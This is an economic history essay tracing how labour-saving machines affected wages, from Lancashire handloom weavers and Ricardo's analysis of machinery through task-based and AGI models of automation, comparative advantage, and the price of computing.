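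In 1813 there were too few power looms to explain it. There were 2,400 of them and 212,000 handloom weavers. Even if each power loom had done the work of seven and a half handlooms, as the best did by the mid-1820s, together they would have matched only 18,000 handlooms. On the same generous assumption, the 14,150 power looms of 1820 would have matched 106,000 handlooms, so by then they could have been serious competitors.

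Overcrowding better explains the early fall in handloom weavers' pay. The number of weavers rose by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820, while their pay was collapsing. The trade had taken in many people in the good years, and it remained easy to enter when pay fell. Wars and blockades had also closed foreign markets to British cloth at times before 1815, and discharged soldiers then added to the number of people looking for work.

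The power loom explains why handloom weavers' pay never recovered. Their pay fell further, to 75 pence, by 1830, and the trade had almost disappeared by 1862. The historian E. H. Hunt, whom Acemoglu and Johnson cite, says that the mechanisation of weaving forced wages down most decisively after 1820. This history is therefore good evidence that a machine can destroy a trade, but weaker evidence that the power loom alone caused the first and steepest part of the fall in pay.

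### Why weavers stayed, and what the factory took from them

Until about 1815 the average handloom weaver still earned more than the average factory worker, so weavers had little financial reason to leave. After that, they could find little other work. Cotton factories added only 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820. Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), a summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research, points out that no other industry was booming, spinning was already mechanised, and repairing power looms created too few jobs to make up the difference. Landowners had also enclosed much of the common land, which made it harder to return to farming.

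David Landes put more weight on the weavers' stubbornness. He thought they refused to give up their independence for better-paid work under factory discipline, and *The Industrial Revolution* similarly describes a man reluctant to give up control over his hours and habits. This explanation is more plausible after 1820, when factory workers earned about a quarter more and factory weaving jobs began to grow quickly. But factory owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control, so many older men who said they would never enter a mill may not have been able to get a job in one.

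The historian E. P. Thompson described what weavers gave up when they entered the factories. In a weaver's cottage, young children wound bobbins, older ones checked the cloth for faults, and the parents shared the loom and did other work. The family could talk or sing as they worked, and could choose when to eat. In a factory, the owner set the hours and an overseer watched the work. Thompson wrote that weavers also felt they lost status when a man who had directed his own work became a mere "hand", and that they resisted the power-loom sheds "until poverty broke down all defences".

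A comparison of wages leaves all of this out. If a weaver turned down a factory job that paid a quarter more, his independence was worth at least that much to him. But it was worth less than it had been in the 1790s, because a man who had to work 14 hours every day to feed his family had little choice left about when to work.

Thompson thought the factory also changed who had power over pay. Factory owners in some districts agreed not to hire workers who had left another employer, while the law prevented workers from bargaining together until 1824. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that under these conditions, even a machine that raised the demand for labour might not have raised wages much. That is plausible, but it cannot be tested with the Lancashire evidence, because weavers were no more able to vote in the 1790s, when their pay was high.

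### Machine-breaking and petitions

Workers attacked spinning machines several times in the 1770s, and a 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines because they took people's work. Schneider suggests this may have been the first proposed tax on automation.

The best-known machine-breakers are the Luddites of 1811 to 1816, who claimed to follow a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Smith, in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*, connects them with wider concerns about work and community. Many of them were not attacking new technology. Nottinghamshire stocking knitters had used knitting frames for generations, and they broke the frames of employers who cut rates or made shoddy goods. In Lancashire, however, crowds did attack factories with power looms in 1812.

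The most destructive attacks on power looms came in April 1826, when rioters in east Lancashire smashed more than a thousand in a few days. Trade had slumped, and a weaving family near Colne that could earn 19 shillings a week in 1825 could earn less than 12 in 1826. Protest against spinning machines had faded when displaced workers could find other work, which displaced weavers could not find in 1826. The attacks made little difference to the spread of power looms, and there were at least 100,000 by 1833.

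Most weavers protested peacefully, by petitioning Parliament for help with wages. When Parliament did little, many began to demand the vote. Discontent among weavers was one reason perhaps 60,000 people gathered at St Peter's Field in Manchester in August 1819. Troops attacked the crowd in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. The distress of these years probably also helped change Ricardo's mind about machinery.

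### Whether other workers gained

Quick gains for workers elsewhere might have justified the weavers' losses, but cheaper cloth saved working families little. Clothing took up only about 8 per cent of their budgets, so halving its price would have cut their spending by about 4 per cent.

Economic historians agree that average real wages in Britain hardly rose before 1815, and that they rose steadily from the middle or late 1830s. They disagree about the years between. Gregory Clark finds that real wages grew by 51 per cent from 1815 to 1851. Allen finds 25 per cent and Charles Feinstein finds 21 per cent. All three use similar figures for money wages, so their results differ mainly because they measure prices differently.

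Bread is the most important item. Clark estimates its price from the price of wheat, because he thinks bakers were lowering the quality of their loaves. Allen uses recorded prices for a standard loaf, whose quality the law defined. He attributes the widening gap between wheat and bread prices to better milling, more competition and the end of generous official mark-ups. Acemoglu and Johnson find Allen more convincing because he has direct evidence of what people paid, whereas Clark infers the poorer quality from the prices. Their judgement seems right, although it leaves some doubt about exactly when real wages began to rise.

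The choice of wage series can also affect estimates of real wage growth. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda used farm wages and found that real wages rose by 13 per cent between 1770 and 1833 at Clark's prices, and 8 per cent at Allen's. Clark's own wage series gives 40 per cent for the same years.

This does not change the result for handloom weavers, whose money wages fell by 59 per cent between 1806 and 1820, but it matters more for factory workers, whose money wages were almost flat. Acemoglu and Johnson say in one place that factory workers' real wages barely increased over these years and in another that they fell by about 10 per cent. Either way, workers in Britain's fastest-growing industry did not share much of its success.

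The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) takes a more favourable view of the period. It accepts that wages grew slowly, but says they had grown no faster in the previous half-century. It attributes the slow growth to the gradual spread of steam power, which kept productivity from rising quickly across the economy. It also notes that the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860. This evidence is a good reason not to blame machines for low wages throughout Britain. It is less informative about the people machines replaced, because the population grew about as fast as employment, and a new job in a Manchester mill in 1850 did not help a woman who had lost her spinning work in 1800.

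### Why weaving jobs grew in the United States

American evidence is more encouraging. Bessen, writing for the IMF (2015), says that during the nineteenth century power looms automated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weaving jobs increased. Cloth became so much cheaper, and people bought so much more of it, that mills needed more weavers.

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019), output per worker in the American cotton textile industry as a whole rose nearly thirtyfold over the century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. If imports and working hours had stayed the same, the industry would have needed a little over three times as many workers. Employment later fell in American mills weaving cotton and artificial fibres, from more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, after demand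 had stopped keeping up with productivity and imports had taken much of the market.

British cotton followed a similar course for much of the nineteenth century. Its total workforce grew from 168,000 in 1788 to 455,000 in 1862, despite a fall in the 1840s. Factory weaving jobs rose from 3,000 in 1813 to 75,000 in 1833, but many went to women and children, while men who had learned to weave at home kept working there for less and less money. Bessen's count of factory weavers and Acemoglu and Johnson's account of handloom weavers can therefore both be correct.

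## How economists explain the effect of labour-saving machines

A machine that halves the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth puts half the weavers out of work unless something else restores demand for them. Most of the economics of machinery is about what might restore that demand and when that fails to happen.

### Re-spending the savings

The oldest suggestion is that employers use the money a machine saves to hire people for other work, an idea later called compensation theory. Ricardo gave one of the clearest accounts of it in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He had given up the idea by then, and began the chapter by explaining what he used to think.

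Ricardo imagined a machine that let the same workers make four times as many stockings when people wanted only twice as many. If there were 100 stocking-makers, 50 could now supply the whole demand and the other 50 would lose their jobs. But their employer would still have the capital that had paid their wages, and it would earn nothing while idle, so he would use it to hire people to make something else. Ricardo was sure the new goods would sell because he agreed with Adam Smith that people's desire for better houses, clothes and furniture has no limit, unlike their appetite for food. Money wages would stay the same and goods would be cheaper, so workers would gain too, apart from the trouble of changing jobs.

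As late as 1819, Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson, who quote the speech, call the modern form of this belief the "productivity bandwagon", the expectation that whatever raises output per worker will eventually raise wages. The weavers' boom after 1780 seemed to support this belief. The stocking example, however, omits the cost of the machine. If the employer has to buy or build it, he may not have enough money left to hire the other 50 workers.

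### Ricardo's second thoughts

The economist John Barton wrote to Ricardo in 1817 that machinery could reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo rejected the argument then, but his 1821 chapter reasons in much the same way. He imagined a capitalist who runs a farm and a workshop with £20,000 of capital. Buildings and tools account for £7,000, and the other £13,000 is a stock of food and other necessities. Over the year the capitalist pays his workers £13,000 in wages, which they spend on this stock, and they produce new necessities worth £15,000. He puts £13,000 of this towards the next year's wages and keeps £2,000, a 10 per cent profit on his capital.

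One year he has half the men build a machine, while the other half produce necessities as usual. The table shows his accounts in pounds.

| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Each year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, tools and machine at the start | 7,000 | 7,000 | 14,500 |
| Fund for wages at the start | 13,000 | 13,000 | 5,500 |
| Necessities produced | 15,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Machine produced | 0 | 7,500 | 0 |
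| Profit | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The sums are correct. At the end of the building year the owner has £7,000 in buildings and tools, a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. After he takes his usual £2,000 from the necessities, he still has capital of £20,000, but only £5,500 of it can support workers, so at unchanged wages he can hire 58 per cent fewer people than before.

The workers notice no change while they are building the machine, because the capitalist pays all of them as usual. Workers lose their jobs a year later because half of them spent that year building the machine instead of producing food. The capitalist has no reason to mind, since his profit is the same. In *Theories of Surplus Value*, Marx quotes another passage from Ricardo with the same figures, in which a man with £20,000 of capital does not care how many men it employs.

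Ricardo argued that work in clothmaking could fall even if people still wanted as much cloth as before. Farmers bought much of the cloth with food, which the clothier passed on to his workmen. A clothier with fewer workmen needs less food, so the farmers have less to offer him, and their wish for cloth no longer creates work for anyone.

Ricardo decided that he had been wrong to assume that a country's total output must rise whenever profits and rents do. He now thought that workers were often right to fear machinery, and that their opinion was "not founded on prejudice and error".

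Ricardo also answered his own argument. Machines make goods cheaper, so a capitalist can live as well as before on less money and save the rest. Ricardo thought that such savings would "soon" make up the loss, but he gave no figures for how long it would take. If the man in the example could now live on £1,500 a year, he could add £500 a year to his wage fund. Replacing the missing £7,500 would then take 15 years, or about ten if he also reinvested the 10 per cent profit on what he had added, and even ten years is a large part of a working life.

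He added that the example makes the change look more sudden than it is. Employers usually buy machines gradually, using new savings rather than money that already pays wages. The demand for labour then keeps growing, though more slowly than capital does. He still opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody in Britain.

Later economists treated the example as a special case. Senior's *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* restated it in 1830 as one of two ways machinery could harm workers. The other was for a machine to use up more of the goods workers live on than it produced. Ricardo had described something like this with horses. A farmer who employs 100 men may find that he would earn more by feeding horses the food that supports 50 of them. Unless his income rises enough to keep those 50 men as well, they have to leave farming.

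Ricardo's mechanism does not describe the cotton industry well. It depends on a fall in total output, but annual imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million pounds in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s. The number of handloom weavers was also still growing when their pay collapsed. Ricardo's example does prove the more limited point that an employer can have good reason to install a machine that leaves his workers worse off, and that competition between employers does not automatically prevent this.

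### Why inventors try to save labour

Ricardo also linked the use of machines to wages. "Machinery and labour are in constant competition", he wrote, and an employer often cannot use a machine profitably until wages rise. Economists now use the term induced innovation for the broader idea that when one input to production is expensive, people look for inventions that use less of it.

Allen's explanation of the spinning machines is a theory of this kind. He adds cheap energy to high wages: machines that replaced labour with capital and fuel paid in Britain when they did not pay elsewhere. Inventors had little reason to spend years on a machine that nobody would buy. Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, tested the argument on the spinning jenny by asking what return a woman would have earned if she replaced her wheel with a 24-spindle jenny. The number of days' work she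 saves in a year is:

*S* = *Y* × *D* × (1 − 1/*P*)

*Y* is the number of days in the year on which she spins, *D* is the fraction of each day she spends on it, and *P* is how many times faster the jenny is than the wheel. Allen's most likely values are 250 days, 0.4 and 3, so she saves about 67 full days. The return *r* is the rate of interest at which these savings, over the *n* years that the jenny lasts, are worth just what it cost:

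*J* = (*w* × *S* − *m*) × [1/(1 + *r*) + 1/(1 + *r*)² + … + 1/(1 + *r*)ⁿ]

*J* is the price of the jenny, *w* a full day's wage and *m* the yearly cost of repairs. In England, 67 days' wages at 6¼ pence a day come to about 35 shillings. Repairs take 7 shillings, which leaves 28 shillings a year from a machine that cost 70. Over ten years, that is an annual return of 38 per cent. A French spinner saved 30 livres a year and spent 14 on repairs. Her machine cost 140 livres, so the 16 livres left each year gave a return of 2.5 per cent. For India, Allen had to guess the machine's price, and he found a loss. Other investments at the time paid about 15 per cent.

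This fits what spinners did. By 1788 Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies spinning cotton. France had only about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-supported factories, although the French government had obtained a jenny from Lancashire in 1771 and tried to popularise it.

The French result, however, depends heavily on an estimated price. Allen had no prices for 24-spindle jennies, so he used half the price of much larger ones. His English figure of 70 shillings is twice what a small jenny reportedly cost in Lancashire in the 1770s. If the true price in France was also half his estimate, the same formula gives a French return of about 30 per cent, and French spinners should have wanted jennies too.

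Allen also assumed that a woman with a jenny would make the same amount of yarn in less time. Critics objected that she would more likely keep working and sell more. If she sold three times as much yarn at the same price, Allen's figures would give a return of more than 50 per cent even in France. Allen agreed that this was more realistic, but replied that the jenny still did not pay in France once he counted the carding and reeling that the extra yarn required.

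The reply has some merit because spinning was only about half the work. Allen estimates that a pound of cotton yarn took 2.07 days to make, including one day of spinning. A jenny that spins three times as fast cuts the total to 1.4 days, so a woman who does every step herself makes only about 48 per cent more yarn. At Allen's prices, an Englishwoman would still earn a return of more than 20 per cent on the machine, but a Frenchwoman would not recover its cost within ten years.

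Spinners turned the jenny by hand, so this calculation does not include energy. The jenny is therefore a test of Allen's claim about wages but not of his claim about cheap fuel.

### The dispute over spinners' pay

Scholars disagree about whether British spinning was a high-wage trade. Humphries and Schneider estimate that most hand spinners earned 3 to 4 pence a day, not the 8 pence Allen used in his later work. They also estimate that a spinner made about two and a half pounds of yarn a week, whereas Allen assumed a pound a day.

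Allen replied that nobody knows how many hours these women worked, and that many of the output records come from charity schemes and spinning schools, whose workers were probably slow. He had always assumed that a typical spinner worked 40 per cent of full time. Since 40 per cent of 8 pence is 3.2 pence, he thinks the new evidence supports him.

Both sides rely on the same passage in Richard Guest's 1823 history of cotton, which gives the cost of spinning a pound of ordinary weft in 1760 as 9 pence. Allen divided this by a female servant's daily wage of about 8¼ pence and concluded that spinning a pound took 1.09 days. Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, point out that Guest also wrote that a weaver used 12 pounds of weft in 14 days and that three adults were needed to prepare and spin it. If half of their work was spinning, a spinner made 0.57 pounds a day. At 9 pence a pound,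 she would have earned about 5 pence a day, which is between the two sides' estimates of full-time pay. This reading seems better because it uses Guest's own figures for time, though he was writing 60 years later and did not name his source.

The disagreement about hours affects Allen's calculation only through a spinner's daily earnings. His formula for the return on a jenny multiplies the full-time wage by the fraction of the day worked, and uses neither figure separately. Allen used 40 per cent of 6¼ pence, or 2½ pence a day, for 250 days. A woman who earned 3½ pence a day but had work on only 180 days would earn about the same in a year, so the jenny would save her about as much. The jenny could therefore still have been profitable in England even if spinners earned little. Whether it was more profitable there than in France depends on what French spinners actually earned, and Humphries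 and Schneider say that Allen lacks records of this.

Humphries and Schneider's evidence is more damaging to Allen's explanation of why the machines appeared when they did. Yarn merchants paid by the pound, so they did not care whether a pound took a spinner one day or two. If expensive labour prompted the inventions of the 1760s and 1770s, the price of spinning a pound should have risen beforehand. They added 1,726 observations to their records and found no such rise around 1760. Allen's own series once included a peak of 12 pence a day around the time of the inventions, but he has since left that figure out.

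Humphries and Schneider suggest that inventors may have wanted machines that let cheap child workers produce as much as adults. Allen answers that women worked both the spinning wheel and the spinning jenny, so the less women earned, the less money a jenny could save. This is a good argument against low wages as a motive for the jenny, but it does not explain the timing either.

The theory of induced innovation is about which machines people build, and doesn't explain what happens to the workers. But it suggests that high wages encourage mechanisation, as the handloom weavers' wages did in the 1790s. Mechanisation should then become less attractive as wages fall. When weavers' pay fell, employers saved less by replacing them, which may be one reason so many were still weaving by hand in the 1830s.

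### When lower prices create more jobs

In Ricardo's example, some stocking-makers lose their jobs because output per worker quadruples while demand only doubles. If demand rose eightfold, the trade would need twice as many workers as before. The effect on employment therefore depends on how much demand grows when the price falls.

Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, *e*. If a 1 per cent fall in price leads people to buy about 2 per cent more, *e* is 2. Suppose output per worker rises by a factor *A*, and competition brings the price down in proportion. Sales then rise by a factor of *A* to the power *e*. Each worker makes *A* times as much, so employment changes by a factor of:

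*A*^*e* / *A* = *A*^(*e* − 1)

For a tenfold rise in productivity, this gives:

| Elasticity *e* | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32 times as high | 3.2 times as high |
| 1 | 10 times as high | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as high | about a third of the former level |

The elasticity in the stocking example is 0.5 if the price falls to a quarter of its original level. In nineteenth-century American cotton, consumption rose a hundredfold while productivity rose nearly thirtyfold, which implies an elasticity of about 1.35. The true figure was probably lower, because the American population and its income were also growing, so people would have bought more cloth anyway.

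Elasticity can also change as a product gets cheaper. When the price of shirts falls, someone who owns one may buy two more, but someone who owns twenty has little use for another. If an industry's productivity rises tenfold while *e* is 1.5, and tenfold again while *e* is 0.5, employment first triples and then falls back to where it started. An observer halfway through would have had good reason to think that machines create jobs. Employment in American textile mills followed roughly this pattern, with a long rise and a later fall, although imports contributed to the fall.

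The condition that the price falls in proportion to the rise in output per worker is also hard to meet, because labour is only part of the cost. Suppose labour is half the cost of cloth and raw cotton the other half. A tenfold rise in output per worker cuts the labour cost by 90 per cent but the price by only 45 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise to about 2.5 times their former level, and employment falls to about a quarter. The textile industry partly avoided this problem because cotton grown by enslaved people on American plantations became abundant at the same time.

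The same reasoning explains why spinning machines were so good for weavers. Suppose yarn makes up half the cost of cloth and its price falls by 80 per cent. Cloth becomes 40 per cent cheaper, and with an elasticity of 1.5 people buy a little over twice as much. A yard takes as long to weave as before, so the trade needs more than twice as many weavers. Mechanising one stage of production creates work for the people who do the other stages by hand. After the power loom mechanised weaving, no hand-worked stage of similar size remained to employ the weavers.

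### Dividing work into tasks

The elasticity model covers a single industry. To explain wages across a whole economy, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, start from which tasks people do and which machines do. In the simplest version, producing everything the economy makes takes a great many tasks, and each accounts for the same share of total income however cheap it becomes. If people do a share *b* of the tasks, they receive a share *b* of total income *Y*. This is the labour share. Dividing it among *L* workers gives the wage:

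*w* = *bY* / *L*

In the formula, the wage depends on both *b* and output per worker, *Y*/*L*. Machines usually raise output per worker, but they also lower *b*, so the wage may not rise in the way the productivity bandwagon implies. The table shows an economy with 100 workers.

| | Share of tasks *b* | Output *Y* | Wage *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.60 | 1,000 | 6.00 |
| Machines take over tasks, output unchanged | 0.50 | 1,000 | 5.00 |
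| Output rises 10 per cent | 0.50 | 1,100 | 5.50 |
| Output rises 20 per cent | 0.50 | 1,200 | 6.00 |
| Output rises 10 per cent, with new tasks for people | 0.56 | 1,100 | 6.16 |

The wage falls from 6 to 5 because of displacement, the loss of demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect pushes the wage up. Machines do the tasks more cheaply, so output rises and there is more income to spend on the tasks that people still do. With *b* at 0.50, output has to rise by more than 20 per cent to make workers better off than before.

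New tasks are kinds of work that did not exist before and that people still do better or more cheaply than machines. In the example, they bring *b* back up to 0.56, and a rise in output of about 7 per cent then restores the old wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. In their model, automation always lowers the labour share and may lower the demand for labour, whereas new tasks always raise both.

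A machine that saves a little money can be worse for workers than one that saves a lot. An employer will replace a telephone operator with a recorded menu even if the menu is only slightly cheaper. The operator loses the job, and the small saving creates hardly any demand for other work. A machine that cut the cost of the same task by 90 per cent would displace no more people and would leave customers with far more to spend on other things.

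Even when wages rise, the machines' owners may gain much more than the workers. If output in the example rises by 30 per cent and *b* stays at 0.50, the wage rises by 8 per cent, from 6 to 6.50, while the owners' income rises by more than 60 per cent, from 400 to 650.

The strongest argument for optimism within this way of thinking is that machines may become plentiful while labour stays scarce. Acemoglu and Johnson note that wages and output per worker should generally rise together if the cost of capital does not change with demand. Anyone can then add machines at the same cost, so competition limits what machine owners earn, and the gains go to workers. A steady cost of capital is more plausible over decades than over a few years, when new machines may be expensive and the savings to pay for them limited.

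Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the model to the United States using industry data. They attribute the slower growth of employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. Because the data do not record who or what performs each task, they infer this from changes in labour's share of each industry's income, which can also change for other reasons, such as weaker trade unions.

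The model also suggests that the handloom weavers lacked new tasks to move into. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, new tasks became a central feature of British industry only when the railways began to spread in the 1830s, and became widespread only after about 1850. Railways and heavy industry then needed people for jobs that had hardly existed before, and manufacturers hired more designers, repairers and clerks. Most of this work came too late for a weaver who lost his living in 1820.

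### What the models take for granted

The mechanisms that bring back demand for labour differ from model to model, but all of them depend on the following premises.

- Machines cover only a limited range of tasks. Ricardo reassured his readers that people would always have to make machines and help to work them. The elasticity formula likewise assumes that each yard of cloth still takes some labour, or else no increase in sales could create a job. In the task model, a *b* of zero means a wage of zero, however much output rises.

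- People keep an advantage in some of the other work. The employer in the stocking example has to find it worthwhile to spend his idle capital on workers and not on a second machine. Ricardo's farm labourers could look for work in manufacturing or as servants because a horse could do neither. New tasks help workers only if employers do not give them to machines from the start.

- Workers have the time and bargaining power to benefit. The formulas compare one settled state with another and leave out the years in between, when a displaced worker has to eat, learn a new trade and perhaps move to another town. They also assume that employers compete for workers and so pay them what their work is worth. Hand spinners could not count on this even before the jenny. In Suffolk, Humphries and Schneider note, the yarn masters met once a year at the wool hall and agreed on what they would all pay.

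## What changes if machines can also learn the new jobs

British railways created work for people in the 1830s and 1840s partly because no machine could lay track, sell tickets or keep a station's accounts. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that new tasks for people have so far appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones. But those earlier machines could not learn. If a company can train an AI system on a new job as soon as there are examples of it, the job may never need many people.

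### Four reasons to expect a different outcome

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that workers recovered from earlier machines. Even when machines did 90 per cent of a farmer's job, the farmer could do ten times as much of the remaining 10 per cent. When machines did almost all of the job, people moved to factories and later to offices. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he gives four reasons why AI will probably be different: its speed, its breadth, the way it displaces people according to their ability, and how quickly developers can fix its weaknesses.

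Anthropic sells AI to employers, so this forecast is also a claim about how much its products could be worth. But Amodei also calls for higher taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies, which makes the forecast look less like advertising. His commercial interest is a reason to check each argument separately. The power loom is a useful test because it ruined a trade despite having few of the features he describes.

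**Speed.** Amodei says that in two years AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. He expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The power loom took decades to improve and spread, which was still too fast for many weavers. Amodei concedes that speed makes a transition more painful but doesn't prevent an eventual recovery, so speed alone makes AI different from earlier machines only in degree.

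A graduate who cannot find work in finance can usually try consulting or law, which need similar abilities. The power loom could only weave, but AI may affect all three of these fields at once, and Amodei expects it to be good at the new jobs too. However, a learning system needs examples or a way to score its attempts, and a completely new job may have neither. People might therefore do the new work first, but it is uncertain how long they would keep it.

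Amodei says that AI systems have progressed from mediocre to very strong programmers, and fears that AI will displace less able people across many occupations at once. Spinning machines at Pucklechurch also displaced the less skilled spinners first, but a poor spinner might still have been good at something else. Displacement by ability is the least convincing of his reasons, because ability cannot be ranked on a single scale. Brynjolfsson (2022) points out in *The Turing Trap* that a 1970s pocket calculator could multiply better than the most intelligent person.

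A machine that does 99 per cent of a job can still create work for people if somebody has to load it. The power loom left weavers such work. Crompton's spinning mule also needed people to work it, and the self-acting mule came 46 years later. AI companies collect tasks that a model fails at and train the next model on them. Image generators, for example, used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers. Amodei says developers usually fix such weaknesses within months.

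Inventors had to find a separate mechanical solution for each task the loom could not do, whereas AI developers can use much the same training method for many different tasks. The method works less well where success is hard to score, and it cannot give an AI system the legal right to sign a prescription. Still, AI systems can do many kinds of work and can be trained to do more, which is a serious reason to doubt that people will keep an advantage in new work.

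### When automation outruns the supply of machines

Economists have modelled what would happen if AI could do every task that people do, which is often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or understanding a student's question, and treat a new job as a new combination of them. Writing instructions for a language model, for example, was a new job that combined the old tasks of deciding what one wants, drafting a request and judging the answer. A machine that could already do all the small tasks could do the new job from the start.

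This is an assumption, and combining familiar tasks in an unfamiliar setting may be difficult in itself. But if it is right, new jobs do not add to the share of tasks that only people can do. Call this share *b*. Suppose there are *L* workers and *K* machines, and that each machine can do as much as one worker at any task within the machines' range. *A* stands for productivity. Korinek and Suh assume that plenty of one task only partly makes up for a shortage of another. For the degree of substitution they use in their simulations, output *Y* and the wage *w* are:

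*Y* = *A* / [(1 − *b*)²/*K* + *b*²/*L*]

*w* = (*bY*/*L*)² / *A*

These formulas apply when *K*/*L* is greater than (1 − *b*)/*b*, because there are then enough machines for people to do only the tasks that machines can't. Below that ratio, some people do the same tasks as machines, and an extra worker adds no more output than an extra machine. Output is then *A*(*K* + *L*), and the wage is *A*.

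The table shows hourly wages for an assumed economy with 100 workers and an *A* of £10.

| Share of tasks only people can do | Wage with 400 machines | Wage with 1,600 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | £10.00 | £10.00 |
| 0.6 | £22.50 | £26.30 |
| 0.4 | £25.60 | £48.00 |
| 0.2 | £10.00 | £62.50 |
| 0.1 | £10.00 | £27.20 |
| 0 | £10.00 | £10.00 |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines make most things plentiful and what people still produce becomes scarce by comparison. As machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into the few that are left, much as displaced workers crowded into handloom weaving, and wages fall. With 400 machines, the wage is back to £10 when a fifth of the tasks still need people. Quadrupling the number of machines delays the fall, but when *b* reaches zero the wage is £10 however many machines there are.

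Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. With the values they assume, capital can eventually grow by 18 per cent a year. Wages grow by about 2 per cent a year if *b* shrinks by 1 per cent a year, and by 6 per cent if it shrinks by 15 per cent, but they collapse if it shrinks by more than 18 per cent. No large economy has sustained growth of 18 per cent a year, so wages could collapse even if *b* shrinks more slowly than that.

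They also simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. In both cases wages collapse before machines can do everything, and in the faster case this happens after only about three years. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse and then recover after about nine years, when there are enough machines to make people scarce again. That recovery may come too late for someone who loses a job at 55.

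Two additions to the model have opposite effects on wages. If production depends on something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall to the return on a machine even when automation is slow. If AI also speeds up research, *A* rises, and wages can grow again after the collapse. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two effects, so their model does not show which would be stronger.

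### The price of computing as a limit on wages

Computing power is not free, and that gives human work some value even after full automation. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out how much. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, including physical work by controlling machines, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. If a task takes *α* units of computing to do what one worker does in an hour, the amount of work done in an hour is:

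*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

Here *L* is the number of people doing the task and *Q* is the amount of computing used on it. An employer will not pay a worker more than the computing would cost, so if each unit costs *p*, the hourly wage cannot exceed *p* × *α*. If *H* is the computing needed to replace all workers and *Q* now stands for all the computing in the economy, labour's share of income cannot exceed:

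*H* / (*Q* + *H*)

Suppose, for illustration, that replacing any worker takes 5 units of computing and that each unit is worth £2 an hour. A worker can earn up to £10 an hour. In an economy with 100 workers and 4,500 units of computing, replacing all the workers would take 500 units (*H*), output is £10,000 an hour, and workers receive 10 per cent of it. If computing grows tenfold, output rises to £91,000 an hour. Workers still earn £10 an hour, but their share of income drops to about 1.1 per cent. As computing keeps growing, their share approaches zero even though their wage doesn't fall.

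Restrepo does not expect AI to take over every task. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while live entertainment may be supplementary. In his account, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, but some supplementary work may be done only by people because it pays too little to justify the computing power. People could continue doing that work, but their wages would not rise.

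Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a separate zone and produce things the old way, so they would not work outside it for less. This is consistent with Korinek and Suh because his baseline is an economy with no computing at all. In the table above, the wage after full automation is also no lower than with no automation, though it is far below the peak in between. The proof also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the workers needed land for their zone, they would have to outbid the AI economy for it.

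These predictions are about the long run. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, the computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people. Amodei expects the hardware that trains one powerful model to run millions of copies of it. For both to be right, most work would have to take far less computing than a brain uses. Arithmetic does, as a pocket calculator shows, but nobody knows how much computing most jobs need.

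Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, so he is not fully independent of Amodei. Readers can check his mathematics without trusting him, but he and Amodei both assume that AI will be able to do all work.

### Comparative advantage

Many economists reply that people will always find work because of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than somebody else would. *AGI will not make labor worthless* applies this to AI. A highly skilled person might be the best worker on an assembly line, but they cannot teach at a university while working there, so less skilled people get the assembly jobs. An AI system busy with valuable work likewise leaves other work for people.

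The argument is correct about who does what, but it does not guarantee a decent wage. The next table uses assumed figures.

| | Translations in an hour | Lesson plans in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

The AI system could produce five translations in the time it takes to write a lesson plan, while the person could produce only one, so the person has a comparative advantage in lesson plans. If an hour of the AI system costs £2, it can produce a lesson plan for 10p. No school would pay a person more than that, so the person earns 10p an hour. This is better than the 2p they could earn from translation, but a 12-hour day would bring in £1.20, which is not enough to live on.

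If computing were so scarce that the AI system cost £200 an hour, the same person could earn £10 an hour from lesson plans. Comparative advantage determines which job is best for a person, and the price of computing limits what that job pays. That price could stay high if people kept finding valuable new uses for AI. But manufacturers can build more computers whenever computing sells for much more than it costs to supply, whereas nobody could manufacture more skilled workers.

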